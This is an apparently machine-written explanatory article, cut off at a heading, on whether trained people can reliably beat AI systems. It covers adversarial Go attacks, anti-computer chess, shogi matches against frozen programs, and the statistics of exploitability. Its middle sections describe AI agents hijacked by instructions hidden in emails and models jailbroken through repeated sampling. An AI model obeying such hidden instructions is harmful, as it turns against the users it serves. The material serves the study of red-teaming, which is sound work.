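# Can trained people reliably beat AI systems? Expertise in human–machine contests, from chess to language models

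## What it means to beat a machine reliably

In human–machine contests, people compete against computer programs at tasks where the result is easy to agree on, such as chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), poker, Go and several video games. Since about 2022 people have also competed to make language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, break their developers' rules. Programs overtook the best humans at the board games some time ago, at least in ordinary matches. But a program that can beat every champion can still lose repeatedly to a lesser player who knows its weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against a version of KataGo, a program much stronger than any professional.

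Distinguishing average performance from worst-case performance resolves most of the puzzle. Average performance, which match results and world rankings measure, is how a program does against the opponents it usually meets. Worst-case performance is how it does against the most dangerous possible opponent. Pelrine's games suggest that a large gain in average performance does not bring the worst case up with it, even in Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to expect that Go is where this would be most likely to happen: the programs play far beyond human ability, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and the game is inherently adversarial, so training for strength should also train defence.

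### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has an exact way to state the worst case. Take a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and fix one player's strategy, meaning the full set of rules (dice rolls included) by which that player picks a move in every situation. The best response is the strategy that does best against that one fixed opponent. If both sides play perfectly, each can expect a certain average result, the value of the game. Exploitability is how much the best response gains beyond that value. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall of a strategy π as

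δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

where v* is the value of the game, b(π) is the best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is what π earns on average against it.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The value of the game is 0, because nobody can gain on average against a player who throws each shape a third of the time. If a player instead throws rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, an opponent who always throws paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, averaging 0.1 points a round. Always throwing rock breaks even, and always throwing scissors loses 0.1. Paper is therefore the best response, and the first player's exploitability is 0.1.

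In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws paper has an edge over an opponent who favors rock, but loses every round to anyone who always throws scissors. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about testing game programs against a fixed set of opponents, which can reward a brittle program that exploits their quirks but is easily exploited itself. The gain from exploiting an opponent is also limited. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker programs, treats the best response as a ceiling, the most that a player with full knowledge of an opponent can win per hand on average. Against the opponent who favors rock, that ceiling is 0.1 points a round. After 100 rounds the paper player leads by 10 points on average, but luck still leaves them level or behind in about one series out of eight. After 1,000 rounds that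 almost never happens, so a real weakness can take a long match to show.

In large games nobody can compute the best response, because the calculation has to cover the whole game. Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at around 10^160, for example. So researchers build an attacker, measure how much it wins, and treat that amount as a lower bound on the true exploitability.

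Even a simple method can expose a program's weaknesses. Local best response, a method for poker, looks only a short way ahead and estimates the rest with a simple rule. *DeepStack* (2017), the paper on a poker program of that name, applied it to three entrants from recent runnings of the Annual Computer Poker Competition. All three lost more to it than they would have lost by folding every hand. A player who always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of three quarters per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the programs' losses to bet translation. They had worked out their play in a simplified game with fewer bet sizes, so they had to convert every real bet into one of those sizes.

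A newer case comes from Legends of Code and Magic, a card game that researchers designed for AI competitions. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) tested the reigning champion, ByteRL, against a new program that looks ahead before each turn. One version of the new program won 50.5% of its games. Rubin then froze each program and trained an attacker against it. The attackers won about 90% of games against ByteRL and 62% against the new program. The search settings differed somewhat between the two tests, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a gap of about 28 points is large for programs that were about even head to head.

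Exploitability is also a flawed measure in games like chess and Go, where only winning counts. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the best response beats both every time. The two programs differ in how hard the winning line is to find. Tseng and colleagues include this difficulty in their definitions of robustness. They ask whether a program makes game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much training computation an attacker needs to beat it, and whether the program can overcome its weakness when given more time per move.

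### Why a rating hides the weakness

Chess and Go players compare strength by Elo rating, a single number for each player. The gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of winning. A player rated 400 points higher should win ten times for every loss. After each game the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, by more if the result was a surprise.

The method assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) note in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that rock, paper and scissors would all receive the same rating, so the formula would give each side a 50% chance in every pairing, although each result is certain. They also found a similar cycle among three Go programs: Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a network that judges positions and the other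 a network that proposes moves.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the program named first | Win rate from Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (judging) against AlphaGo (proposing) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (proposing) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (judging) | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites work that also found non-transitive results in records of human chess, the game for which Arpad Elo designed the system.

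Researchers disagree about how much rock-paper-scissors cycles matter among the strongest players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that Go contains cycles at least 2^1000 strategies long, but argued that they occur mostly among mediocre strategies. They compared a game to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the extent of such cycles at that level. The top narrows towards the tip, so skill should decide nearly every contest among the very best players. They saw this shape in the nine games they examined.

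Wang and colleagues object with a cycle of their own. They trained a program that beats KataGo but loses to a novice. The novice would lose to any professional, and professionals lose to KataGo. In the formal version of the spinning top, strategies fall into layers and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one, so a cycle has to fit inside a single layer. This cycle would put a novice and a superhuman program in the same layer. The spinning top may still fairly describe players who are all trying to play well, but an attacker who cares only about beating KataGo doesn't have to play well in general.

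### The machines

A classical chess program searches a tree of positions connected by legal moves. It tries its own moves, then the opponent's replies, then its answers to those replies, until time runs out. Lines that reach the end of the game have a known result, but most stop earlier, so the program scores their final positions with a rule based on the pieces left, king safety and other features. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and the opponent will choose the lowest, and plays the move with the best resulting score. It goes wrong when the scoring rule misjudges some type of position, or when the bad consequences of a move come after the point where the search stopped.

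KataGo combines search with a neural network, which is a very large formula. Training adjusts the numbers in the formula until its outputs fit a set of examples. For any Go position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). The search then builds a tree of positions, adding one at a time and favouring moves that look promising. The number of positions it examines before a move is its number of visits. The training examples come from self-play, in which the program plays copies of itself. Training repeatedly shifts the policy towards the moves that the search settled on and the value towards the actual winner. In theory, an idealised version of self-play ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit, but the actual network learns only from positions that its own games reach. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing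 a single opponent with identical habits discourages exploration and leaves the program with a way of judging groups of stones that works in nearly every game but fails badly in a few.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers train the network on a vast amount of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Because the output is drawn at random, whether the model refuses a request depends partly on chance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the unsafe answers it observed as ones that training had made unlikely but not impossible. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it do things such as read email or run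 programs. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces a weakness of agents to the way they receive the developer's instructions and outside material in one combined input. As a result, an agent can follow an instruction hidden in an email as if it were legitimate.

### What the winner has to know

The word "expert" covers three abilities in these contests. Domain skill is being good at the task itself, such as playing Go or knowing biology. Target knowledge is knowing how one machine behaves and where it errs. Attack skill is a practised method for finding and using weaknesses in machines of a given kind, and it carries over from one target to the next. A chess grandmaster who has never faced a computer has a great deal of domain skill but no target knowledge or attack skill. Someone who has spent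 months getting chatbots to misbehave may have plenty of attack skill but no domain skill in a subject such as chemistry.

CAISI's tests suggest how much target knowledge helps an attacker. Its staff, with colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, attacked an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. The team then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best new attack succeeded in 81%. Because the team had both target knowledge and attack skill, the increase does not isolate the effect of either. It does show that testing an agent against existing attacks may reveal little about how well a tailored attack would work.

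The value of such knowledge depends on the terms of the contest. A challenger who gets only one attempt must know the weakness in advance, but can search for it if given a thousand. Searching works much better with feedback. A Go player sees the program's reply to every move, whereas someone who sends an email written to manipulate an AI agent may never learn what the agent did with it. A private copy of the machine allows unlimited practice. Wang and colleagues gave their attacking program "gray-box" access, meaning that it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. They add that an attacker might develop a method on an openly available system and then use it against a closed one.

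Reliability also depends on whether the opponent stays the same. A best response is tailored to one fixed strategy, so the paper player loses the edge as soon as the rock-lover changes habits. This can't happen with a frozen system, because its strategy never changes. If developers patch the system between contests, the attacker has to find new weaknesses faster than they can repair the old ones. Tseng and colleagues report that after KataGo's developer trained the Go program on examples of a known attack, that attack no longer won any games. When the attacker was trained further against the repaired program, its win rate recovered to 92%.

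### How many wins count as reliable

Pelrine won 14 of his 15 games without computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. That is 93%, but 15 games is a small sample. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for his win probability runs from roughly 68% to 99.8%. A player at the lower end would win 14 or more games out of 15 only 2.5% of the time, and a player at the upper end would win 14 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. With 140 wins out of 150, the interval would run from about 88% to 97%. So the record rules out a lucky streak by an inferior player, but Pelrine's long-run loss rate could be anywhere from one game in three to one in several hundred. The calculation also assumes the same odds in every game, which is doubtful if the player is still learning, and it applies only to the version of the program he played.

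Someone who attacks a language model often needs to succeed only once. If each try works with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At 2% per try, 100 tries give 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A player in a long match needs something closer to consistency, which is harder to achieve. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every repeated try works. By that standard, an attack that works 90% of the time succeeds on all ten of ten tries only 35% of the time.

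Real tries are not independent, though, so the 87% can be badly wrong. A 2% average might mean that every request has a 2% chance of getting through. It might also mean that two requests in a hundred always get through and the rest never do, in which case 100 tries at one randomly chosen request have a 2% chance of success, the same as a single try. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the cases in between by letting the chance vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown probabilities. If the average is 2% and most requests are close to zero (for example, with parameters 0.1 and 4.9), 100 tries at one request have about a 27% chance of at least one success. An attacker who draws a new request at random for each try still has an 87% chance.

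CAISI's figures show the same effect. Its staff ran five hijacking tasks 25 times each. A single try worked 57% of the time on average. If tries were independent with equal odds, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion. But the average success rate after 25 tries was 80%, because some tasks were far harder than others. Both sides' behaviour during the contest also changes the odds. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better on later tries, and a developer who notices the attempts can end them by blocking the account.

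With language models, someone also has to decide what counts as a win. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests, without any tricks, to Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. When asked once, it refused all 50. They then asked for 100 answers to each request. A simple check for common refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful attacks, while a second language model, which judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, counted 25 successes.

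## Chess players learn to play against computers, 1978 to 2015

A chess program could not calculate past the point where its search stopped, which gave human opponents one large weakness to exploit. From the 1970s, a few masters developed a style of play, called anti-computer chess, to take advantage of this limit. Two world champions later tried it for large prizes.

### How far a program could look

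A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that examined every line would multiply its work by 35 for each additional ply (one move by one side). Alpha–beta pruning reduces this work by dropping a move as soon as the program finds a reply that refutes it, without examining the other replies. At best, pruning doubles the depth a program can reach in a given time, so each additional ply multiplies the work by about six (the square root of 35 is 5.9).

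Those figures allow a rough estimate of search depth. In 1976, Northwestern University's Chess 4.5 examined fewer than 1,500 positions a second. In three minutes, a normal allowance for a tournament move, it could examine at most 270,000 positions, enough to search between six and seven plies. According to IBM's paper *Deep Blue*, the company's machine of that name examined 200 million positions a second in 1997, enough for about thirteen plies in the same time. Deep Blue was more than 100,000 times as fast as Chess 4.5 but, by this estimate, searched only twice as far ahead. Real programs searched further along lines full of captures and checks and less far elsewhere.

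The horizon effect is the error a program makes because it looks only a limited number of moves ahead. Suppose a program looks ten plies ahead and an enemy pawn will become a queen on the sixteenth. Unless its scoring rule gives enough weight to advanced pawns, the program ignores the danger. A program that is bound to lose a piece may also find a few forcing moves that delay the loss past the tenth ply, and then score the position as though the piece were safe.

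Closed positions make such errors more likely. When the two sides' pawns block each other, there is little to capture, so nearly every line the program searches ends with the same pieces on the board, and its choice depends on the finer terms of its scoring rule. Slow plans also make errors more likely, because their benefits appear only after the last move the program searches. Some players also tried to leave the opening book, a stored list of good early moves, as soon as possible, so that the program had to find its own moves while the board was still full. This had little success in tournaments. An unusual opening is often slightly bad, and the player can't use their own preparation either.

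### A slow plan that worked

On 16 November 2003 in New York, Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, won a game that is the textbook example of how to play against a computer. His opponent was X3D Fritz, a version of the commercial program Fritz that he played wearing 3D glasses. He had lost the previous game of the four-game match and needed a win.

By move 12 Kasparov, playing White, had pawns on b6, c5, d4 and e3. Each directly faced a black pawn, so none of the eight could move. Fritz had helped to lock the position. In *Kasparov,G (2830)*, an annotated record of the game, Mueller (2003) criticises two of Fritz's pawn moves and suggests that the first, on move 7, may already have lost the game.

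Black's pawn on a5 was now weak, and Kasparov brought his queen and a knight towards it. On move 14 Fritz set a trap by putting a bishop where a pawn could take it. The capture would have cost Kasparov his queen. He made a quiet rook move instead, Fritz moved the bishop back, and the knight took the a5 pawn. Mueller was surprised that Fritz's score still showed no large disadvantage.

Black's only good plan was to advance the kingside pawns and attack the base of White's pawn chain at e3. Fritz never moved any of those three pawns. Mueller wonders whether the programmers had discouraged moves that weaken the king's shelter. Such a rule would be sensible in most positions, but here it would have steered Fritz away from the only good plan it had.

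Between moves 23 and 33, Kasparov walked his king from the centre to the far corner, behind his own pawns. He pushed his a-pawn up the board and gave it away on move 29, which drew Black's b-pawn aside and left no black pawn able to stop his own pawn on b6. Fritz, meanwhile, moved its king into the corner, out again and back in. Its operators resigned on move 45. ChessBase, the company that publishes Fritz, reported that the program still evaluated White as only about a pawn and a half ahead. ChessBase also gave a sample continuation in which nothing could stop the b-pawn eight moves (16 plies) after the final position.

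Black's position was not lost at move 12. The Washington Times (2003) compared it with an almost identical one in which the American grandmaster Samuel Reshevsky had White and lost. A closed position also did not guarantee Kasparov a win. ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout* explains that he had reached the blocked kind of position he wanted in game two as well. Then, short of time, he left a rook unguarded and lost.

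### Levy's bet

David Levy, the Scottish champion, had worked out the approach 25 years earlier. In 1968 he bet the computer scientist John McCarthy that no program would beat him within ten years. Levy staked £500 when he earned £895 a year, and other researchers later raised the total to £1,250. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he says he prepared by checking each position for tricks of three, five or perhaps seven moves, about as far as the programs could look, and then making moves whose point would emerge much later.

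In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, by 3½–1½. He took his method of slow play too far in the first game, and the program reached an endgame a piece ahead but failed to win it (Harding 2003, *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?*). Levy won the next two games. With a comfortable lead, he tried a sharp, unsound opening in game four and lost, then returned to slow play and won the match in game five.

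But Levy was the better player. He estimated that the program was rated at least 200 points below him. The Elo formula predicts that a player with a 200-point lead will score 76%, and Levy scored 70%. The match result is therefore no evidence that his method helped. The evidence for the method comes from the contrast between game four and the other games.

Levy's later matches are more informative. In 1984 he played Cray Blitz, the world computer champion, after training with Danny Kopec, another international master, on what he called the "do-nothing" strategy. He won 4–0, although one of those wins may have been a forfeit after a hardware fault. In 1989 he prepared with Kopec again and used the same strategy against Deep Thought, but lost 0–4 despite getting a very good position in the first game. Deep Thought had performed at 2745 on the American rating scale in a tournament the year before,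 which would put it about 250 points above Levy's old rating. The formula would give him about three-quarters of a point from four games against such an opponent, so he scored less than his rating predicted.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

IBM hired the builders of Deep Thought, who developed it into Deep Blue. Kasparov had easily beaten Deep Thought in 1989 in a two-game, fast-play match (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). In Philadelphia in February 1996, he lost the first game to Deep Blue but won the match 4–2. In the last game, which resembled his later win over X3D Fritz, Kasparov's pawn chain shut in Deep Blue's pieces until only its king could move without an immediate loss.

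Kasparov learned about Deep Blue as he played, and the program barely changed during the match. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team said in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that they had been very cautious about altering it between games because they had no time to test changes properly.

Deep Blue's engineers had more than a year before the rematch, and they used it partly to remove the weaknesses that people had been exploiting. Their adviser was Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster who had been the top scorer in the Harvard Cup, an annual contest between grandmasters and programs, in 1993, 1994 and 1995. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, he played test games that exposed gaps in the machine's chess knowledge, which the engineers then filled. Harding notes that one addition let the machine value a rook on a blocked file that it could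 open later.

Kasparov knew much less about the new machine. IBM did not give him its recent games, while its team could study hundreds of his. The rules also let the developers modify the program between games, and IBM said they did so to fix weaknesses that play had revealed. Kasparov avoided his usual openings and aimed at the faults he expected a computer to have. He won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. Harding concludes that the anti-computer approach backfired. Kasparov later complained that it wasn't his style of chess.

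It is hard to say how far IBM's repairs decided the match. Kasparov resigned game two in a position that later analysis found to be a draw, and he lost game six in 19 moves after entering an opening line that experts already knew was bad. In the three draws, he had advantages that he couldn't convert into wins. Harding thinks this was partly because Kasparov had underestimated the machine in endgames. That failure fits the idea that he was playing against a weakness the machine no longer had.

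### Kramnik in Bahrain

Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's world title in 2000, got much better terms for his eight-game match against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. The organisers had planned the match for 2001. Laight (2001), in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*, reposted a statement from that September which shows that Kramnik's team had received a copy of the program in August and would soon get the final version. The arbiter would use test positions to check that the same program played in the match. After the postponement, ChessBase had to freeze the code several months before the match, and Kramnik received exactly that version, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Kohlmeyer (2022), in *20 years ago*, adds that two grandmasters helped him prepare for two weeks. If a game went past 56 moves, he could adjourn overnight and analyse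 the position with his own copy of Fritz.

Between games, ChessBase could still change which opening-book lines the program preferred and add up to ten plies of new moves. The organisers thought this was enough to stop Kramnik from repeating a winning game he had found at home.

Kramnik's main idea was to trade queens early, because queens create most of the tactics that a tired person overlooks. In principle the trade also helps a computer, which can search further ahead when there are fewer possible moves. The players traded queens before move ten in each of the first three games, of which Kramnik drew one and won two. In game two he turned a small advantage into a won endgame. Frans Morsch, one of Fritz's developers, complained that Kramnik was getting every position he wanted.

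After a draw in game four the players had two days off. Kohlmeyer writes that the team programmed Fritz better during the break, while Harding suspected changes to the program or at least to its opening book. The rules allowed changes only to the opening book, which may well have been enough. In game five Fritz's operators got an open position with queens on the board. Kramnik was under pressure, with 15 minutes left for six moves (ChessBase, 2002), when he blundered a piece. In game six he gave up a piece for a direct attack, the kind of play computers defend against best. He lost again, resigning a position that analysts later judged drawn, as Kasparov had done in game two in 1997. The last two games were drawn and the match ended 4–4.

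### The last even matches

Kasparov drew both of his matches in 2003. Against Deep Junior, an Israeli program, each side won one game and the other four were drawn. ChessBase's *Deep Junior strikes back* judged that Kasparov's position in game three, which he lost, had probably been winning with perfect play. According to FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3*, Junior gave up a bishop on move ten of game five to expose Kasparov's king, and he forced a draw by repetition rather than work out the consequences at the board. In the final game he offered a draw in a decent position because, he said, he feared a blunder. His match against X3D Fritz finished 2–2. ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (3)* acknowledges that four games are too few to separate opponents so evenly matched.

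Computers then pulled ahead of top players. In 2005 Hydra, a machine with 64 processors and custom hardware, beat Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, by 5½–½. That score corresponds to a lead of roughly 400 Elo points, although six games are too few for a precise estimate, and critics said that Adams had prepared less well than Kasparov and Kramnik. In November 2005 Ruslan Ponomariov, a former world champion, beat Fritz in a team event in Bilbao. This is the last known win by a person against a top program under normal tournament conditions.

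A year later, Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz despite having good access to the program. He received a copy in mid-October 2006, about six weeks before their match in Bonn. He could also see the program's opening book on its display while it was still playing from the book. ChessBase could make only limited changes to the book during the match. Kramnik drew four games and lost two. In game two, he overlooked that the program could checkmate him on its next move. In game six, needing a win to level the match, he chose a sharp opening and lost badly.

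In three of these matches, the player used slow play in some games and gave it up in others, so the two approaches can be compared. For 2002, the table counts a game as slow if the queens were off the board before move ten.

| Match | Points from slow games | Points from other games |
|---|---|---|
| Levy against Chess 4.7, 1978 | 3½ of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Kramnik against Deep Fritz, 2002 | 2½ of 3 | 1½ of 5 |
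| Kramnik against Deep Fritz, 2006 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 1 |

The contrast is large, but the players did not choose at random how to play each game. Levy took a risk because he was ahead, and Kramnik's bad games in 2002 came when he was tired and annoyed with himself. ChessBase (2003) reported that the statistician Jeff Sonas found a link between an aggressive style and failure against computers, which gives the contrast some outside support.

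The first column also shows that by 2006 slow play no longer won games, though it still kept Kramnik out of trouble apart from one terrible oversight. When it had won games earlier, the machine was not clearly stronger than the human. Levy outrated Chess 4.7. Mueller's record lists Kasparov at 2830 and X3D Fritz at an estimated 2807, so ratings alone would have predicted a close match. Chess therefore supports the limited claim that target knowledge could offset a modest gap in strength but not one of several hundred rating points. A weakness later found in Go persisted in a far stronger program.

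### Why the tactics stopped working

Deeper search is part of the answer, because it covers more of a slow plan and turns many judgements that once needed chess knowledge into simple calculation. *Computer Chess and Search*, a survey of the field, illustrates this with Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine that won a world championship playoff against a more selective program. The survey calls the result perhaps the best evidence yet that deep search more than makes up for missing knowledge. Programmers also learned to use search extensions, which follow critical lines beyond the normal depth. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of Deep Blue's builders, list these extensions among the reasons for its success, along with a complex scoring rule.

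Later chess programs did not improve through raw speed alone. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins, one draw and a performance rating of 2898. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Its strength must have come from choosing better lines to search and judging the resulting positions better.

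Neural networks later took over much of the work of evaluating positions. A network trained on huge numbers of games can learn that a locked pawn chain is worth having without a programmer writing a rule for it, and programs that use such networks handle long-term plans at least as well as people. By 2006, before these programs arrived, classical programs had already put tournament wins out of people's reach.

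A few successes came after that date. The best known is a game that Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, won against the program Rybka in 2008 by anti-computer play. They played online with three minutes a side, a speed at which Harding had already considered computers unbeatable in practice. So some of the old weakness remained. But one win doesn't show how often such play worked, especially when a player could keep starting fast games until he won one.

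### Playing with extra pieces

Once people could no longer hope to win on equal terms, organisers gave them an advantage at the start. Vadim Milov, ranked 28th in the world, played Rybka in 2008. With an extra pawn and the first move, he won 1½–½. With a rook against a bishop or knight, he won 2½–1½, although he had Black in every game. He lost ½–1½ in two games without a handicap.

In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 in games that the program started without a knight. Later that year a version of Komodo with a neural network gave Nakamura two pawns in eight 15-minute games, and by the usual account he drew three and lost five. The players, speeds and versions all differed, so these results give only a rough range for the gap between people and programs. They may also understate the gap, because strong human players giving odds steer towards positions where their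 opponent is likely to go wrong, while a program that assumes perfect replies has no particular reason to do so.

### Arimaa, a game designed to favour people

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed the game Arimaa to exploit the weaknesses of chess programs. He published it in 2002 and offered $10,000 to the first program that could beat three top players, over three games each, on an ordinary home computer. The offer was to run until 2020.

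In Arimaa a player makes up to four steps per turn, which gives about 17,000 possible turns, compared with 35 moves in chess. A computer that could look eight turns ahead for each side in chess could look only about three ahead in Arimaa. Players also arrange their own pieces before the start, in 64,864,800 possible ways, so a useful opening book is impossible. Only about 3% of steps capture a piece, compared with 19% of moves in chess, and players compete for position much longer before any piece leaves the board. Careful players could nearly always keep the game slow, and as late as the 2014 challenge a person beat the leading program without losing a piece.

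The next year a program won the prize by seven games to two. Its author, David Wu, had written his undergraduate thesis on ranking Arimaa moves and evaluating positions, and he later developed KataGo. Syed had ruled out special hardware so that only better software could win. For 13 years his rules had prevented programs from beating people through deep search, but they did not stop a program that was better at choosing which moves to examine.

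## Shogi and poker professionals against frozen and repaired programs, 2012 to 2017

The chess matches had no settled rule on whether developers could alter a program between games, so shogi and poker allow a clearer comparison of frozen and repaired programs. From 2014, the organisers of the main shogi matches gave each professional the program he would face and barred its developer from changing it. In the best-known poker match, in 2017, a supercomputer worked to repair the program's weaknesses every night.

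### Practising on the opponent

In shogi, a player who captures a piece can later drop it on almost any empty square as their own. Drops give a program many more moves to consider than in chess, so shogi programs took longer to catch up with people. They did so in a series of matches called the Denō-sen. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)* (Takizawa, 2020) lists all 20 games, of which the professionals won five, lost 14 and drew one.

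| Year | Professionals' wins and losses | Thinking time per player | Practice copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0–1 | 3 hours | Yes, on a PC |
| 2013 | 1–3, one draw | 4 hours | Each developer decided |
| 2014 | 1–4 | 5 hours | Yes, frozen |
| 2015 | 3–2 | 5 hours | Yes, frozen |
| 2016 | 0–2 | 8 hours | Yes, frozen |
| 2017 | 0–2 | 5 hours | Yes, frozen |

Kunio Yonenaga, the 68-year-old president of the Japan Shogi Association and a retired champion, played the first game, in January 2012, against Bonkras, the reigning computer champion. According to Takizawa, Bonkras's developer gave him a PC with the program installed, and Yonenaga played many practice games. The PC was much slower than the bank of servers he faced in the match. Bonanza's developer, whose published code many others had built on, had also told him that programs in the Bonanza family behaved strangely if White opened with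 an odd king move. Yonenaga played that move and for a while seemed to have Bonkras hemmed in, but it broke through and won. Although the tip didn't win him the game, it is an early case of knowledge about one program carrying over to related programs.

In 2013 five active professionals each played a different program. Kōru Abe, who was 18, had practised on a copy of his opponent, Shueso, and knew that it tended to attack too early. He let it, and won. The other professionals lost three games and drew one. Yasuaki Tsukada got the draw after he was losing badly to Puella Alpha and moved his king into the enemy camp. Shogi pieces mostly attack forwards, so a king that gets behind them is very hard to checkmate. If both kings get there, the players count pieces, and a player with enough gets a draw. Programs of the time handled such positions poorly, and Tsukada collected just enough pieces.

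Hiroyuki Miura, a professional in the top division, had no comparable way to prepare for the machine he faced. He could study the program, GPS Shogi, but the version in the match ran on about 700 computers, according to *現役プロ棋士に勝ち越したコンピュータ将棋* (2013), a Japanese technical account of the match. Miura relied on standard opening theory and had the better position early on, but he lost. The Japan Times' *Pro shogi players defeated by computer programs* (2013) reports that he apologised for "failing to fulfill his duty".

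The organisers then changed the terms in the professionals' favour. For the 2014 match, each program had to run on a single six-core processor, and developers could not change their programs after a qualifying tournament in November 2013, so the professionals had the months before the match to practise. When one developer got permission to fix a bug in his program, YaneuraOu, the repaired version also turned out to be stronger. After complaints, the organisers restored the original.

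Even so, the professionals lost four games out of five. Masayuki Toyoshima won the other, against YSS, and said he had played close to a thousand practice games against the program. His win suggests that a practice copy helps only a player who practices with it extensively, though it is a single game and Toyoshima was also one of the strongest of the five.

Two professionals played rematches against programs that had beaten them, with different results. Kōhei Funae lost to Tsutsukana in April 2013 and beat the same version that December. Tatsuya Sugai lost to Shueso in March 2014 and lost again in July, with eight hours to think instead of five.

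### AWAKE and the 21-move game

The professionals won their only series in 2015. All five were in their twenties or early thirties, while two of the 2014 team had been over 40, and younger players were generally more used to studying with computers. Shintarō Saitō beat the program Apery in the first game without any special trick.

The second game, between Takuya Nagase and Selene, ended because of a programming error. A bishop that enters the last three rows may promote to a stronger piece, and there is almost never a reason to decline. Selene's developer had left out the option to decline. Nagase moved a bishop into the zone without promoting it and gave check. Selene did not detect the check and made a move that left its king open to capture, which is illegal and loses the game. Nagase had found the error while practicing. He said afterwards that he was already winning, so the bug may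 only have shortened the game.

The professionals lost the next two games, so the fifth decided the series. On 11 April Chikara Akutsu met AWAKE, a program by Ryōichi Kose. The players exchanged bishops early, which gave each a bishop to drop. Akutsu left an empty square deep in his own camp. A bishop dropped there appears to threaten to promote and win material, but it cannot escape, and Akutsu could capture it some moves later. AWAKE's search stopped before the point where the bishop would be lost. Chess players had exploited this weakness, called the horizon effect, since the 1970s. AWAKE dropped its bishop on move 20. Akutsu replied, and Kose resigned on the program's behalf less than an hour into the game.

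An amateur, Naoya Yamaguchi, had already won with this trap in February, when the organisers offered a million yen to anyone who could beat AWAKE. He was the first to use it in public, but by most accounts Akutsu had also found the weakness on his practice copy, perhaps earlier. Yamaguchi's win came six weeks before the match, but the freeze prevented Kose from fixing the program.

Kose, who had once trained to become a professional, complained that Akutsu had used a trick known among amateurs. He thought drawing out a program's worst move defeated the purpose of having a professional play it. Akutsu said he would not normally play this way, but with the team's result at stake, he had chosen the line that gave him the best chance of winning. Some fans thought the resignation was less sporting than the trick, because Akutsu still had to win the game from there.

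The win was fair under the rules, which encouraged this kind of preparation. But Kose was right that it was weak evidence of who was better at shogi. The game measured AWAKE's worst case. The trap required knowledge of that particular program, and an amateur had already used it successfully.

It is uncertain how much the practice copies helped the professionals in 2015. They won three games that year and one in 2014, when the terms were much the same. If the four wins had fallen at random among the two years' ten games, at least three would have been in 2015 about 26% of the time.

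Later that year the Information Processing Society of Japan ended its project to build a program that could beat the top professionals, because it considered the project effectively a success. Matsubara (2015), in *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* ("Declaration of the end of the computer shogi project"), cites an analysis finding that programs had caught up with the best players. He explains that a program would probably win more games than it lost over a long series, though not every game. The professionals' 3–2 win that spring does not contradict this.

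### Ponanza and the Meijin

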